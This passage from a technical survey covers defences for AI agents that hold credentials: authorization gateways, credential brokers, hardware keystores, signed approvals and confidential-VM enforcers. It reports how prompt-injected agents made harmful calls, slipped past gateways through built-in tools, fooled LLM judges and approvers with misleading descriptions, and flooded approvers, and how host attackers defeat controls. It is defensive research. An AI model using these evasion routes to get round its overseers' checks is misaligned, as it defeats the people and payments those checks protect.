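Kodathala's aiAuthZ is a gateway of this kind, but by default it only checks whether a call is allowed. The agent's own software then makes the call, and so needs access to the credential. An attacker who controls the agent host can take the credential and ignore the result, as with an in-process check. aiAuthZ acts as a credential broker only in an optional mode, in which the gateway inserts the credential and forwards the request itself.

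Kodathala connected aiAuthZ to two agent runtimes, the programs that run an agent's loop and tools. When the runtimes' built-in shell, file and web tools stayed switched on, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and never consulted the gateway. The built-in tools were an alternate path, so this needed no attacker on the host. Kodathala proposes three measures, from weakest to strongest:

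1. A conformance check scans the runtime's configuration files and fails if built-in tools overlap with those of the gateway. It finds mistakes, but a process or host attacker can switch the tools back on after the scan.
2. A restricted network leaves the gateway as the agent's only way out, and the agent has no access to the host's files. Against a host attacker, equipment outside the agent host has to enforce the network restriction.
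3. The gateway keeps all the secrets and replaces named placeholders only after it has allowed a call. A built-in tool that bypasses the gateway then has no credential to use.

Even with the third measure, an attacker who controls the host can send requests to the gateway, so the outcome depends on which requests the gateway accepts.

#### What the 15-model test measured

In the 15-model test, Kodathala ran each of the eight attack scenarios five times and counted a model as attempting an attack if it made the dangerous call in any run. Without the gateway, 14 of the models attempted at least one attack. With the gateway, no attacks succeeded, and its decision added at most 0.03 milliseconds.

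The 0% result is unsurprising given how the test assigned permissions. Every scenario needed a tool that the policy reserved for the agent's owner, and Kodathala registered the caller as a non-owner. The gateway refuses such a call regardless of which model makes it or how persuasive the attack was. Kodathala acknowledges that a deny-by-default policy will obviously deny a forbidden tool, but considers the result valuable because it was consistent across models. The test confirms that the policy works as written, but it doesn't show how well the gateway handles an attack that uses a permitted tool.

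The 0.03 milliseconds appear to cover only the decision, since a round trip to another machine normally takes longer. The extra network time makes little difference in practice, because the model calls took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds.

In another experiment, Kodathala used nine cases based on recorded agent incidents to compare the full design with a version that checked only the arguments of each call. The full design blocked all nine, and the reduced version blocked four. In the five cases that the reduced version missed, someone impersonated the owner and asked for an action the owner was allowed to take. The arguments were acceptable, so the gateway could refuse only by checking who had sent the message.

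This kind of check doesn't stop an attack that runs under the owner's authority, such as when the owner asks the agent to read a malicious invoice. Kodathala tested this situation on AgentDojo's banking tasks with the models Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash, using a policy that allowed payments only to known payees. Each setup had 20 combinations of a task and an attack.

The gateway blocked seven calls that would have served the attacker, including two password changes. But the attacks had failed even without the gateway, so it couldn't lower their success rate. When there was no attack, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% for both models, because the gateway blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee. Since a single payment caused the whole drop, the figure is weak evidence of how often the gateway would block legitimate tasks in other settings. The company in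 the example should still expect the same problem whenever a new supplier sends its first invoice. Someone would have to add the supplier to the list from a machine other than the agent host.

### A gateway that requires an approval for each action

A general policy leaves a host attacker free to send any request the policy permits. He and Yu (2026), in *KedgeFlow*, narrow this by requiring a signed approval, which they call a grant, for each exact action. The service itself may accept only an ordinary credential. The gateway verifies the approval and holds that credential, so it performs the checks that a trusted sink would otherwise perform. In the payment example, it would work as follows:

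1. The agent sends the payment request and the grant. The gateway authenticates the caller and checks that the payee and the amount match the grant.
2. The gateway marks the grant's single-use allowance as spent in a database that all the company's gateways share.
3. It obtains a credential that works only for the bank.
4. It checks that the authority behind the grant still stands, and then sends the payment.

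If the bank's reply is lost, the gateway records the outcome as unknown and does not restore the allowance. As with AID-Guard, someone has to check with the bank whether the payment went through before anyone approves it again.

He and Yu tested this mechanism with 6,560 competing attempts to use 82 allowances, and exactly one succeeded for each allowance. In another test, 32 simultaneous calls with one grant changed the target only once. The gateway also refused requests with a changed target or changed parameters, without using up the allowance. But when He and Yu used a deliberately permissive policy, a harmful action received a valid grant and went through.

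The tests by He and Yu show that the logic works, but not that the credentials stay out of an attacker's reach. Everything ran on one computer, with a scripted stand-in for the compromised agent and a simulated target. Three attempts to connect directly to the target failed for lack of the right credentials. But the test program had access to the credential, so these failures don't show that the operating system would have kept it from an attacker.

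KedgeFlow also relies on path closure. He and Yu say that neither a check within the agent nor a gateway that listens only on the local machine achieves this by itself. They tell operators to look for other routes, including shell credentials, remote sessions, sub-agents and inherited tokens.

### The broker as a target

A shared broker puts many keys in one place. Suppose a company has *n* agent hosts with *m* keys each. During a year, an attacker breaks into any given host with probability *p*, and into a shared broker with probability *q*. The expected number of stolen keys is

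without the broker: *n* × *m* × *p*

with the broker: *n* × *m* × *q*

The broker lowers the expected number of exposed keys only if it is harder to break into than an agent host (*q* < *p*). This is plausible for a small dedicated machine that doesn't run code written by a model. But one successful attack on the broker exposes all *n* × *m* keys. The company can limit this loss by giving each agent its own broker, with only the keys that agent needs.

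Administrative tools can bring the same risk back. Maiti's company used an AI agent to audit its other agents and gave it remote login access to all nine virtual machines. Maiti calls it the most valuable target in the group. If such an agent could also log in to the broker, an attacker who took it over might not need to find a flaw in the broker.

#### Hostile requests

A broker also has to parse whatever a compromised host sends. In the most serious of the nine faults in Tracekit Box, the virtual machine could send an unusually formatted request that named a second website. The proxy's check missed the second name because the programming library parsed the address differently. The proxy then inserted the real secret and sent the request to the approved service. If that service forwarded requests according to the name inside them, it could have passed the secret to the attacker's website,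 and the log would have listed only the approved service.

The fault would have defeated the broker's main purpose, even though the key never entered the virtual machine. The proxy now refuses such requests. Similar mistakes are possible wherever a broker and a service interpret the same request differently. A broker that accepts only a payee and an amount, and builds the bank request itself, gives an attacker much less control over the request than one that forwards arbitrary web requests.

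#### The LiteLLM compromise

Attackers can also compromise a broker through the software it is built from. LiteLLM is a widely used gateway that gives developers access to hundreds of language models, and companies that run it often store their model providers' keys in it. On March 24, 2026, someone published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. FutureSearch was the first to report the attack to PyPI, and its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes code that steals credentials and spreads to Kubernetes clusters.

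In *Security Update* (2026), LiteLLM said it believed the attack came through Trivy, a security scanner used in its automated build process, but had not confirmed this. On the day of the attack, Coopersmith (2026) had also linked it to the wider compromise of Trivy in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, a post to a public security mailing list. If this account is right, the attackers reached the gateway's releases through a security tool.

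The malicious code was close to the code that handles credentials. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, links to a line in LiteLLM's proxy server file for one of the two versions. A company that installed this version as its gateway would have run the attackers' code on the machine that held its keys. Checking the agent's requests wouldn't have helped, because the attack didn't come from the agent.

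LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but NHS England Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) gives almost three hours, from the upload at 10:39 UTC until PyPI quarantined them at 13:38 UTC. Kodathala repeats a secondary source's estimate of about 47,000 downloads. Downloads include automated builds and repeated installations, so this isn't a count of affected companies.

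The incident is only partial evidence about gateways in production. LiteLLM says that customers who ran its official proxy image, which bundles the gateway with everything it needs, were not affected. That image uses fixed versions of its components and didn't install the malicious packages from PyPI. LiteLLM (2026) later reported that a review of its last 20 versions found no signs of compromise.

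Pinning the versions of a gateway's components would have kept these two releases out, but it doesn't help if the pinned version is already malicious. An attacker who gets code into the company's payment gateway can take the bank key and ignore the gateway's limits on payees and amounts. Limits enforced by the bank would still hold, but the company would have to replace the key at the bank before it could trust a rebuilt gateway.

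## Keys held in hardware, and who decides when they sign

An attacker who takes over a payment gateway can copy the bank key because the gateway has to load the key into ordinary memory to use it. Security hardware prevents this, on a gateway or on the agent host, by using the key internally and never releasing it. It can't protect an API key this way, because the company has to send the key to the bank to use it. The company and the bank would have to replace the API key with a key pair, so that the company's hardware signs each request and the bank verifies the signature.

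### How a device keeps a key

Several kinds of device work this way. A hardware security module (HSM) is a dedicated appliance or plug-in card, usually in a data centre. A trusted platform module (TPM) is a security chip that most modern PCs contain. A secure enclave is a protected processor inside a phone or laptop, and a smart card carries a similar chip on a piece of plastic. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, describe PKCS#11, a standard interface through which programs use such devices. A signature takes four steps:

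1. The device generates the key pair internally and releases only the public key.
2. A program on the host opens a session with the device and receives a handle, which is a number that refers to the private key but contains no part of it.
3. The program sends the handle and the data to sign.
4. The device computes the signature and returns it.

An attacker who copies the host's entire memory gets handles and finished signatures but not the keys, and the handles are useless outside their session. This protection is weaker for a key that the company created elsewhere and imported, since another copy may survive. Signing in hardware is also slower. Sambrook and Sovio of Huawei measured about 341 milliseconds per signature on a TPM, compared with about 1 millisecond on SoftHSM, a program that imitates an HSM.

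The device often receives only a digest of the data it signs, so it can't check whether a payment is for $420 or $9,800.

### Misuse without theft

An attacker who controls the host can carry out steps 2 to 4 just as the company's own software does. The device then acts as a signing oracle, meaning it signs whatever the attacker submits. The attacker never gets the key, but can get signatures for as long as they have access to the host.

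This happened to Adobe in 2012. Esler (2012), in *Adobe certification revocation for October 4th*, quotes the company's statement that nobody had extracted its signing key from the HSM. The attackers had instead broken into a build server that was allowed to request signatures and used the normal procedure to request them for malicious programs, so the key's signatures no longer showed that Adobe had approved a program. Adobe's *Security Advisory* (2012) says that on October 4 the company revoked the certificate for all code signed after July 10 and issued newly signed updates for every affected product.

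A process attacker can often request signatures from a key held in hardware. W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), a draft web standard, ties a browser's login session to a key that the device protects. The draft aims to force malware to act on the victim's machine, where it is easier to detect. It does not try to prevent misuse by an attacker who is still on the device, because any program running as the user can probably still request signatures.

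The draft also warns that an attacker who is present when the browser first registers its key can register a key they control instead, then use it from anywhere. The company should therefore register its key with the bank before the agent host handles any outside material, and the bank should ask for evidence that the key is in real hardware.

The device's slowness offers little protection, because at 341 milliseconds per signature a single TPM could still sign about 10,000 payments in an hour. As with DPoP's key-bound tokens, the attacker can also prepare signatures for later use, unless each one must include a fresh number from the bank.

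### Checks in front of the keystore

Since the hardware signs whatever reaches it, something else has to decide which requests reach it. Sambrook and Sovio propose a design for agents that sign documents and code. The decisions are made in a program they call the Agent Kernel, which is ordinary Python software and not part of the operating system. Their five layers work as follows:

1. Registration: the operator registers the agent and the keystore in advance, together with the most that the agent may ever do.
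2. Session: each conversation gets a short-lived encrypted session. It records the user's exact request before the agent reads any outside material, and the agent can't change that record.
3. Fixed rules: the program checks which tools the agent may use, how many signatures it has left and, if the operator has approved a particular document, whether the digest matches. It also marks the session if the agent has fetched a web page.
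4. Judgement: a language model compares the proposed signature with the user's request and can block it. If this judge is unsure, if the session is marked, or if nobody approved a document in advance, a person has to confirm.
5. Hardware: the device signs, and only the signature comes back.

The strength of the protection depends on what the operator knows beforehand. If the document already exists, the operator commits its digest before the agent starts, through a channel the agent can't use. The program then refuses any other document without having to interpret anything. If the agent still has to write the document, such as a fix for a bug it has yet to find, there is no digest to compare, so a person has to decide. Sambrook and Sovio suggest that an operator could similarly commit the recipient and amount of a payment before an agent reads the invoice. The company in the example could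 do this whenever its order records already state what it owes.

Their tests used malicious text in documents and, separately, malicious tool descriptions. The first row below pools three models. The next three rows give separate results for gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 30 trials each, and the last row covers gpt-oss-120b alone.

| Situation | What could stop the attack | Attack success without the checks | Attack success with them |
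|---|---|---|---|
| Digest committed in advance | Digest comparison, and no key file to steal | 18.1% of 144 | 0% of 144 |
| Nothing committed | A person's confirmation | 86.7% and 100% | 0% and 0% |
| Nothing committed, substitute document has an unrelated name | The judge alone | 90.0% and 90.0% | 0% and 0% |
| Nothing committed, substitute document has a plausible name | The judge alone | 76.7% and 73.3% | 80.0% and 66.7% |
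| Nothing committed, user names no document | The judge alone | 63.3% | 66.7% |

The 18.1% combines two setups. In 36 trials, the key was in an ordinary file and the malicious text asked the agent to reveal it. In the other 108, the key stayed in the keystore and only the checks were off. In 18 of these 108 trials, the attacker still obtained the signature they wanted, so a non-exportable key doesn't stop misuse, even by an attacker who controls only text the agent reads.

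The attacks behind the 0% in the second row failed only because nobody answered the requests for confirmation before they timed out. The judge had approved every malicious request. In the matching test with legitimate documents, the test software confirmed requests automatically, so neither test measured whether a person would tell malicious requests from legitimate ones.

The judge stopped every substitution when the substitute document had an unrelated name, but it blocked none of the 60 trials in which the name was a plausible variant of the expected one. Some of those attacks failed for other reasons. Sambrook and Sovio therefore don't rely on the judge for any guarantee, but they keep it because it spares people some of the more obvious requests.

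The checks blocked none of the 10 legitimate tasks the models attempted. The judge added about a second per signature. The TPM was a more serious bottleneck when agents shared it. With 20 agents signing at once, 67 of 100 calls failed, almost all because the agents' five-minute sessions ran out while they waited. Apart from the performance measurements and a set of functional tests on the TPM, the results come from SoftHSM, which has no physical protection.

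#### What happens if the attacker controls the kernel

Sambrook and Sovio exclude a compromised operating system kernel, and a warning in their paper shows why that exclusion matters. The login program OpenSSH can use the same device without going through the first four layers, so they warn operators never to let the two routes share a key. A host attacker can create such a route by reading whatever secret the Agent Kernel uses to open its session, loading the same PKCS#11 library, and asking the device to sign a payment whose digest nobody committed. Moving the Agent Kernel and its HSM to another machine would prevent this and turn the design into a gateway.

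Some devices can enforce a condition on signing themselves. A TPM can tie a key to an outside approver's public key, so that the TPM signs a request only if the approver has signed it first. Even an attacker with kernel access can't bypass this condition. But if the bank can verify signatures, it could check the approver's signature directly, as in the acceptance rule for trusted sinks. The TPM's signature would then add only evidence of which machine sent the request.

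### A passkey for agents

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator combines hardware keys with checks by the receiving service. It adapts the passkey, a key pair that a person's phone or laptop creates for one website and uses in place of a password. The browser, rather than the person, identifies the website requesting a signature, so a fake site can't obtain one that works on the real site. An ordinary passkey requires a human gesture for each signature, which an agent working alone can't provide.

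The authenticator is a background program, separate from the agent, that uses keys in secure hardware. It creates a different key for each agent at each service, so a key for a bank won't work at GitHub. The runtime, the software that launches the agent and manages its connections, takes the place of the browser. It reads the service's address from the live encrypted connection and passes it to the authenticator. The model can request an action but can't choose the address that the signature covers.

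A person sets the agent's limits in a mandate, a statement that names the agent's key, the services and actions the agent may use, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. The person signs the mandate with their own passkey, and the service keeps a record of it. An agent may pass on authority to another agent only if its mandate allows this, and the new mandate can't be broader than the old one.

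For each request, the authenticator checks the mandate and then signs the service's address, a fresh challenge from the service, the action, the mandate's digest and a counter that only increases. The service verifies all of these itself. If the counter fails to increase, someone may have cloned the key, and the service revokes it. If every check passes, the service issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key.

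Service operators also need to know how well the key is protected. Ganesan defines four assurance levels, so that operators can require a level without understanding every manufacturer's hardware. The last column follows from the definitions.

| Level | Where the key is | What a host attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Ordinary software | A copy of the key |
| AL1 | The operating system's key store without hardware isolation, or only a cloud identity | Usually a copy of the key, or the tokens that the cloud identity can obtain |
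| AL2 | Dedicated hardware such as a TPM, on a host that isn't isolated | Signatures for as long as the access lasts |
| AL3 | An isolated environment, such as a confidential VM, that also protects the agent's code | No direct access to the key, if the isolation holds |

Ganesan expects the design would have blocked both the Nx malware and Shai-Hulud, because there would have been no credentials on disk to collect and no way to use the keys elsewhere. The design is unfinished, and this expectation is a judgement rather than a measured result.

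#### If the attacker controls the runtime

Ganesan's threat model leaves out attackers with administrator rights on a developer's machine, where AL2 is the usual level. The payment example shows which parts of the design would withstand such an attacker.

1. The authenticator is supposed to sign only for processes that it launched. Ganesan acknowledges that an administrator can defeat this check, so the attacker's own program can ask for signatures.
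2. The attacker connects to the bank and receives a challenge, and the runtime reports the bank's address. That address is correct, so checking it achieves nothing. The attacker could also connect from another computer and have the runtime report the bank's address anyway.
3. The attacker requests $450 for a listed supplier. The mandate permits this payment, so the hardware signs and the bank pays.
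4. The attacker requests $9,800 for a stranger. The authenticator would refuse, but the attacker can alter it or use the hardware directly. The bank still refuses, because it compares the request with its own record of the mandate.

The address check protects an uncompromised host from a misled model, but gives no protection once the runtime itself is compromised. The mandate still applies in that case because the bank enforces it. A mandate has no field for the limit of 20 payments a day, so the bank would have to count payments separately.

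Suppose instead that the mandate allows larger payments with fresh approval. The authenticator sends a summary of the action to the approver's phone, and the phone's passkey signs a digest. The summary and the digest both come from software on the compromised host, so the attacker could send a summary of the $420 invoice with the digest of the $9,800 payment. The passkey doesn't display what the digest stands for, so the approver would see nothing wrong, and the bank would receive a genuine approval for the $9,800 payment.

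### Showing the approver the real request

In February 2025, attackers stole cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit by altering what its signers saw when they approved a transfer. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) puts the loss at more than $1.4 billion. Bybit required at least three people to approve a transfer, but extra approvers add little protection if they all rely on the same false display. The signers' hardware wallets, which keep keys much as a smart card does, didn't show the full meaning of the transaction, according to Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025). An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* said the signers also approved it without checking the full details on the device.

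An approval therefore needs trusted rendering, in which software outside the attacker's control generates the approver's text directly from the request that will run. European payment rules require something similar for remote payments. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and the approval code becomes invalid if either changes.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, apply this idea to agents in Agent Step-Up, a follow-up to Kodathala's aiAuthZ. It uses a gateway on a separate machine and the approver's phone:

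1. The agent sends its proposed call to the gateway, with an explanation if it wishes.
2. The gateway converts the call to canonical form, computes its digest, and decides whether to allow it, refuse it or ask a person.
3. If a person has to decide, the gateway stores the call and gives the agent only a reference number.
4. The approver's phone loads a page directly from the gateway. The page shows a card that the gateway has built from the stored call.
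5. If the approver agrees, the passkey on the phone signs a challenge that includes the digest, the reference number and a nonce.
6. The gateway verifies the signature, marks the approval as used, and runs the stored call. If the agent has meanwhile submitted different arguments, the gateway runs nothing.

The card lists every recipient in its title, shows hidden characters, and keeps the agent's explanation in a closed box labelled "untrusted". The approver can also tick "allow similar" to approve future calls of the same kind. The gateway then fixes the recipient and account, and lets only the amount and some free text vary, within limits that the signature covers.

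These protections are uncommon in existing software. Kodathala and colleagues examined how ten agent runtimes ask for approval. In four of the eight cases they could test, someone could change the call after it was approved but before it ran. By their reading, none of the runtimes produced a signed record that an outsider could verify.

#### What binding and the card each achieve

Binding the approval to the exact call had the clearest effect. In scripted tests, every attempt to change or repeat an action after approval succeeded when the approval covered only the session, while none succeeded against Agent Step-Up. Kodathala and colleagues also used an automated prover to confirm that, in a mathematical model of the protocol, each approval leads to at most one execution of the approved call. The proof that a person approved that call assumes that the approver bases the decision on the card,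 that only the approver can register the phone's key, and that the gateway's page behaves as designed.

Binding doesn't help if the approver agrees to the wrong call. To test the card, Kodathala and colleagues had agents describe a harmful action as the one the user had asked for. The attacks succeeded in 54% of cases when a simulated approver saw only the agent's description, and in 3% when it compared the trusted card with the task. But when the simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, the rate stayed at 54% even with the card. Removing the explanation reduced the rate to 5%.

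Some products let a language model approve actions in a person's place, so the researchers also tested 15 models in that role. The models caught 30% of attacks when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the trusted card. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, up from none. Most of these refusals happened because the test used placeholder text for message bodies, and without them the rate would have been about 2%. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't estimate how often people would catch the same attacks.

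#### Approval flooding

An attacker who can't forge an approval can flood the approver with requests instead. Without limits on requests, flooding succeeded every time against the simulated approvers. Agent Step-Up allows one open approval card per session and three per user, merges identical requests, and locks the agent out after three refusals. With these limits, flooding still succeeded between 45% and 60% of the time.

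A simple calculation shows why limits help only so much. If an approver wrongly accepts each bad request with probability *e*, and the gateway allows *k* attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − *e*)^*k*

The result is 49% with *k* = 3 and *e* = 0.2, one of the error rates that Kodathala and colleagues assumed for their simulated approver. Reducing *k* further would help but would also lock out an honest agent after fewer mistakes.

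The gateway could also ask for approval less often. In a simulation of approvers who become careless as prompts accumulate, attacks succeeded 35% of the time when the gateway asked about everything and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Most of the successful attacks in the second case were actions that the policy allowed without asking. The ranking of the policies changed with the assumed level of fatigue, so the difference isn't a reason to prefer one of them. For the company, bank-enforced limits on payees and amounts are more dependable than repeated prompts because they don't tire approvers.

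#### Why the phone matters on a compromised host

Kodathala and colleagues also tested a version without the phone, in which trusted software displayed the same card on the agent's own machine and the approver confirmed it there. The phone added no measurable protection. Results without it matched those of the full design in 137 of 140 combinations of scenario and approver, and in every AgentDojo test. The three differences came from the "allow similar" option, which the version without the phone didn't offer.

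This result applies only while the host's display is accurate. In the tests, the attacker could control the agent but never the software that drew the card or received the answer. An attacker who controls the host controls that software too. They could show the approver a card for $420 while the $9,800 request waits at the gateway, or send the confirmation without showing a card. A confirmation on the host produces no signature, so the gateway couldn't tell the attacker's answer from the approver's.

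When approvals are signed on a separate phone, an attacker who controls the host can still choose what to request and how often, but can't change the card or sign for the approver. Kodathala and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their threat model and proofs. They consider the second device worth using when the host may be compromised, or when the company has to prove the approval to an outsider later.

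The phone in turn depends on the gateway, because passkeys sign a challenge without displaying it. An attacker who took over the gateway could show the approver one card and have the phone sign the challenge for another. A bank that verified the signature would accept it, because it would be genuine. To detect the mismatch, the approver would need a device that works out the payee and amount from the data it is about to sign and shows them on its own screen.

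## Isolating the enforcer in a confidential virtual machine

A gateway on a rented machine protects the bank key from an attacker on the agent host, but the company still has to trust the cloud provider, which controls the hypervisor beneath the gateway. A confidential virtual machine (VM) reduces the need for that trust because the processor blocks the hypervisor from accessing the VM's memory and processor state. The provider's software can still delay or stop the VM, but it can't read or alter the data the VM is processing.

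AMD's version of this technology is called SEV-SNP, and Intel's is called TDX. Arm has published a similar design, the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). Intel's older SGX protects part of a program, called an enclave, instead of a whole virtual machine.

The same protection can separate an agent from its enforcer, meaning the component that checks the agent's requests and holds its credentials.

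### What attestation proves

Before the company sends the bank key to a rented machine, it needs evidence that the machine is a genuine confidential VM running the company's own enforcer. Attestation provides that evidence:

1. When the virtual machine starts, trusted firmware computes a measurement *m*, which is a digest of the initial software and settings.
2. The company sends a fresh nonce, and the virtual machine passes it to the firmware.
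3. The firmware returns a token that contains *m* and the nonce, signed with a key that belongs to the processor.
4. The company checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares *m* with the value it expects.
5. If everything matches, the company sends the key over a connection tied to that token.

The measurement describes the virtual machine at launch. If an attacker exploits a bug in the enforcer an hour later, *m* stays the same, and a new token with a new nonce still passes every test. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) state in *Airlock* that attestation doesn't prove that an agent is honest or that "measured software remains uncompromised". CCA also supports measurements that can be extended while the machine runs, but an attacker who has taken over the kernel has no reason to report their own code.

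### Three places for the enforcer

In the layouts below, the agent host is the virtual machine that runs the agent. The outer machine is the operating system and hypervisor beneath it.

| Layout | Attacker controls the kernel of the agent's VM | Attacker controls the outer machine |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer on the outer machine | The enforcer holds unless the attacker breaks out of the VM | The enforcer fails |
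| Enforcer and agent in one confidential VM | The enforcer fails | The enforcer holds if the hardware does |
| Enforcer and agent in separate confidential VMs | The enforcer holds unless its own software or the firmware has a flaw | The enforcer holds if the hardware does |

Tracekit Box uses the first layout, with its broker outside the agent's virtual machine. It relies on ordinary software to contain the agent, and Abdollahi and colleagues cite cases of agents escaping from containers and virtual machines. The second layout keeps the cloud provider out but puts no hardware boundary between the agent and its enforcer, so an attacker who compromises the host can take over both.

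Airlock uses the third layout. Abdollahi and colleagues, from Imperial College London and Microsoft, adapted NVIDIA's agent runtime OpenShell so that the agent runs in one confidential VM and the enforcer in another, the Airlock VM. In their unusually broad threat model, the attacker may control both the kernel of the agent's VM and the whole outer machine, and use them together. The model excludes physical attacks and flaws in the hardware or firmware.

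### A payment and a file through Airlock

The agent's VM has no network card or disk that it can use by itself. It has a virtual socket device and a virtual file system, and the Airlock VM serves both. The $420 payment goes through as follows:

1. The pay tool attaches a fake API key and tries to connect to the bank. A small helper process in the agent's VM intercepts the attempt.
2. The helper passes the request to the Airlock VM through memory that only these two virtual machines share.
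3. The enforcer in the Airlock VM compares the destination and the type of web request with the company's network policy.
4. If the company uses Airlock's ledger, the enforcer waits until an outside service has stored a record of the new connection.
5. The enforcer connects to the bank through the Airlock VM's own network card, replaces the fake key with the real one, and relays the data.

An attacker who controls the agent's kernel can disable the helper and write requests directly into the shared memory. The attacker gains nothing by doing so, because the enforcer treats everything from the agent's VM as an untrusted request, and only the enforcer can open the outside connection.

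However, as with Tracekit Box, the network policy doesn't cover payees or amounts, so the attacker's $9,800 request to the bank still passes. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude misuse of authorized services from their guarantees.

File access works similarly. When a program in the agent's VM opens a file, the VM's kernel sends a request to the Airlock VM, which owns the disk. The Airlock VM first resolves the path and refuses to follow links that lead outside the agent's directory. A policy engine then checks whether the user named in the request may read or write that path, and the Airlock VM serves or denies the request. Unlike an ordinary host, this design protects local files even from an attacker who controls the agent's kernel.

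The agent's kernel supplies the user name in a file request, and that name is unverified. An attacker who controls the host can presumably claim to be the administrator of the agent's VM and get whatever access the policy allows that account. The company should therefore write the rules for that account as if the attacker already had it.

### How the firmware closes the other routes

A virtual machine usually exchanges data with its devices through memory that it shares with the outer machine. A confidential VM can do this too, because its kernel can choose to share some of its memory. In Airlock, an attacker in the agent's VM could use this to bypass the enforcer, by sharing a page with an accomplice on the outer machine and sending data out through that page.

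Airlock blocks this route in the Realm Management Monitor (RMM), a piece of CCA firmware with more authority than either virtual machine's kernel. The RMM controls which physical memory each virtual machine can use. Setting up the pair takes four steps:

1. Each virtual machine gives the RMM a policy that identifies the other by its measurement. Both policies mark the agent's VM as restricted.
2. The RMM checks that the policies agree and that the measurements match the ones it took itself.
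3. It maps one region of memory into both virtual machines and nowhere else.
4. It removes any memory that the agent's VM already shares with the outer machine, and refuses every later attempt to share more.

Nobody can change a policy after the RMM has accepted it. The agent's kernel can request to share a page, but it can't force the firmware to allow it. But an administrator on the host can remove the kernel rules that Khan uses to confine tools to SoundGate. The Airlock VM's attestation token also covers the policy, so the company can check the restriction before sending any credentials.

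The two virtual machines also need to notify each other when new data is ready. The outer machine would ordinarily relay these signals, but in Airlock the RMM delivers them itself and rejects forged ones from the outer machine.

### A record that survives the enforcer

Airlock also logs the agent's file and network activity. The log is in the Airlock VM, so an attacker in the agent's VM can't edit it. A service in the Airlock VM sends the records to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes or deletes existing ones. This protects older records even if the Airlock VM is compromised.

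As in Ganesan's design, each record contains a digest of the previous one. The service groups records into batches, sends a batch every two seconds by default, and keeps the signed receipt. It writes a record every ten seconds even when nothing happens, so that an idle agent can be distinguished from a broken log. Each entry has limited space, so when a batch doesn't fit, the entry includes a digest and a count of the omitted records.

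A new HTTPS connection waits until the outside ledger has recorded it, because nobody can undo a connection once it has left the machine. File requests, unencrypted web requests and domain name lookups don't wait. An attacker who takes over the Airlock VM could therefore erase the last few seconds of records for those requests, but not the record of a connection to the bank. After the takeover, the attacker can also write false records, so the log is trustworthy only up to that point.

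The company also needs to know which software wrote the log. The Airlock VM's attestation token contains a digest of the certificate for its ledger key, and the external ledger accepts entries only from the holder of that key, so a verifier can trace each record to an attested enforcer and the policy in force at the time.

The records don't have enough detail for a payment dispute. The network record shows when the agent connected to the bank, but not the payee or the amount. The company would still need the bank's records for those.

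### What Airlock costs

Abdollahi and colleagues compared Airlock with simpler arrangements on a small development board. The baseline for signals was a notification that went through the outer machine. For messages it was two processes in one virtual machine, and for agent tasks it was OpenShell in one virtual machine.

| Measurement | Baseline | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Signal to the other VM and back (median) | 38.5 microseconds | 9.9 microseconds |
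| 64-byte message and reply | 35.3 microseconds | 30.9 microseconds |
| 256-kilobyte message and reply | 171.8 microseconds | 374.5 microseconds |
| Agent task without the ledger (mean) | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds |
| Agent task with the ledger (mean) | 85.7 seconds | 95.0 seconds |

Large transfers slowed the most, with socket throughput 51% to 70% below the baseline. Throughput for most file operations fell by no more than 14%. The exception was a program that forces every small write onto the disk before it continues, which lost 35%.

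Airlock slowed whole tasks only slightly because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. Without the ledger, Airlock made tasks take 7% longer on average, a rough figure based on 12 tasks with six runs each. Disk-heavy tasks finished 4% faster with Airlock, probably because the agent happened to take fewer steps. The ledger added 259 milliseconds to each new HTTPS connection, or 3.8 seconds per task.

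None of these measurements comes from real CCA hardware. Abdollahi and colleagues report that no commercial processor with CCA was available when they wrote the paper. They used a software emulator to check that the functions work, and measured speed on a board whose chip lacks the CCA extensions, so software had to imitate them. They expect lower overhead on real hardware. The evaluation includes no attacks on the prototype, so the security claims rest on analysis of the design.

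Cloud customers can already rent machines with AMD or Intel processors, but a version of Airlock for those processors would need firmware changes that only AMD and Intel can make. A company that trusts its cloud provider can get a similar separation from the agent host by running an ordinary gateway on another machine. Airlock is more useful to a company that doesn't trust the provider, or that runs agents on laptops without a second machine available.

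### Attested connections between agents

The company may also have agents on several machines that give each other tasks, such as the second agent that pays refunds. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grimlock*, a short design paper from the games company Roblox, describe a guard for this traffic. Each agent runs in its own confidential VM, and each physical machine has one more confidential VM with a proxy. A request from one agent to another takes these steps:

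1. eBPF programs at the edge of the first agent's sandbox redirect the connection to the local proxy.
2. The proxies on the two machines set up an ordinary encrypted TLS connection.
3. They derive a value *cb* from the secrets of that connection, a fresh nonce, the intended recipient and the permissions that the first agent wants.
4. The responding side returns an attestation that includes the digest H(*cb*).
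5. A verifier checks it and issues a short-lived token that works only on this connection and only for those permissions.
6. The receiving proxy checks the token again before it passes any data to the second agent.

The value *cb* prevents an attacker from reusing another machine's attestation. Without it, an attacker could fetch a genuine token from an uncompromised machine and present it on a connection that ends at their own machine. Because *cb* differs for every connection, the reused token doesn't match.

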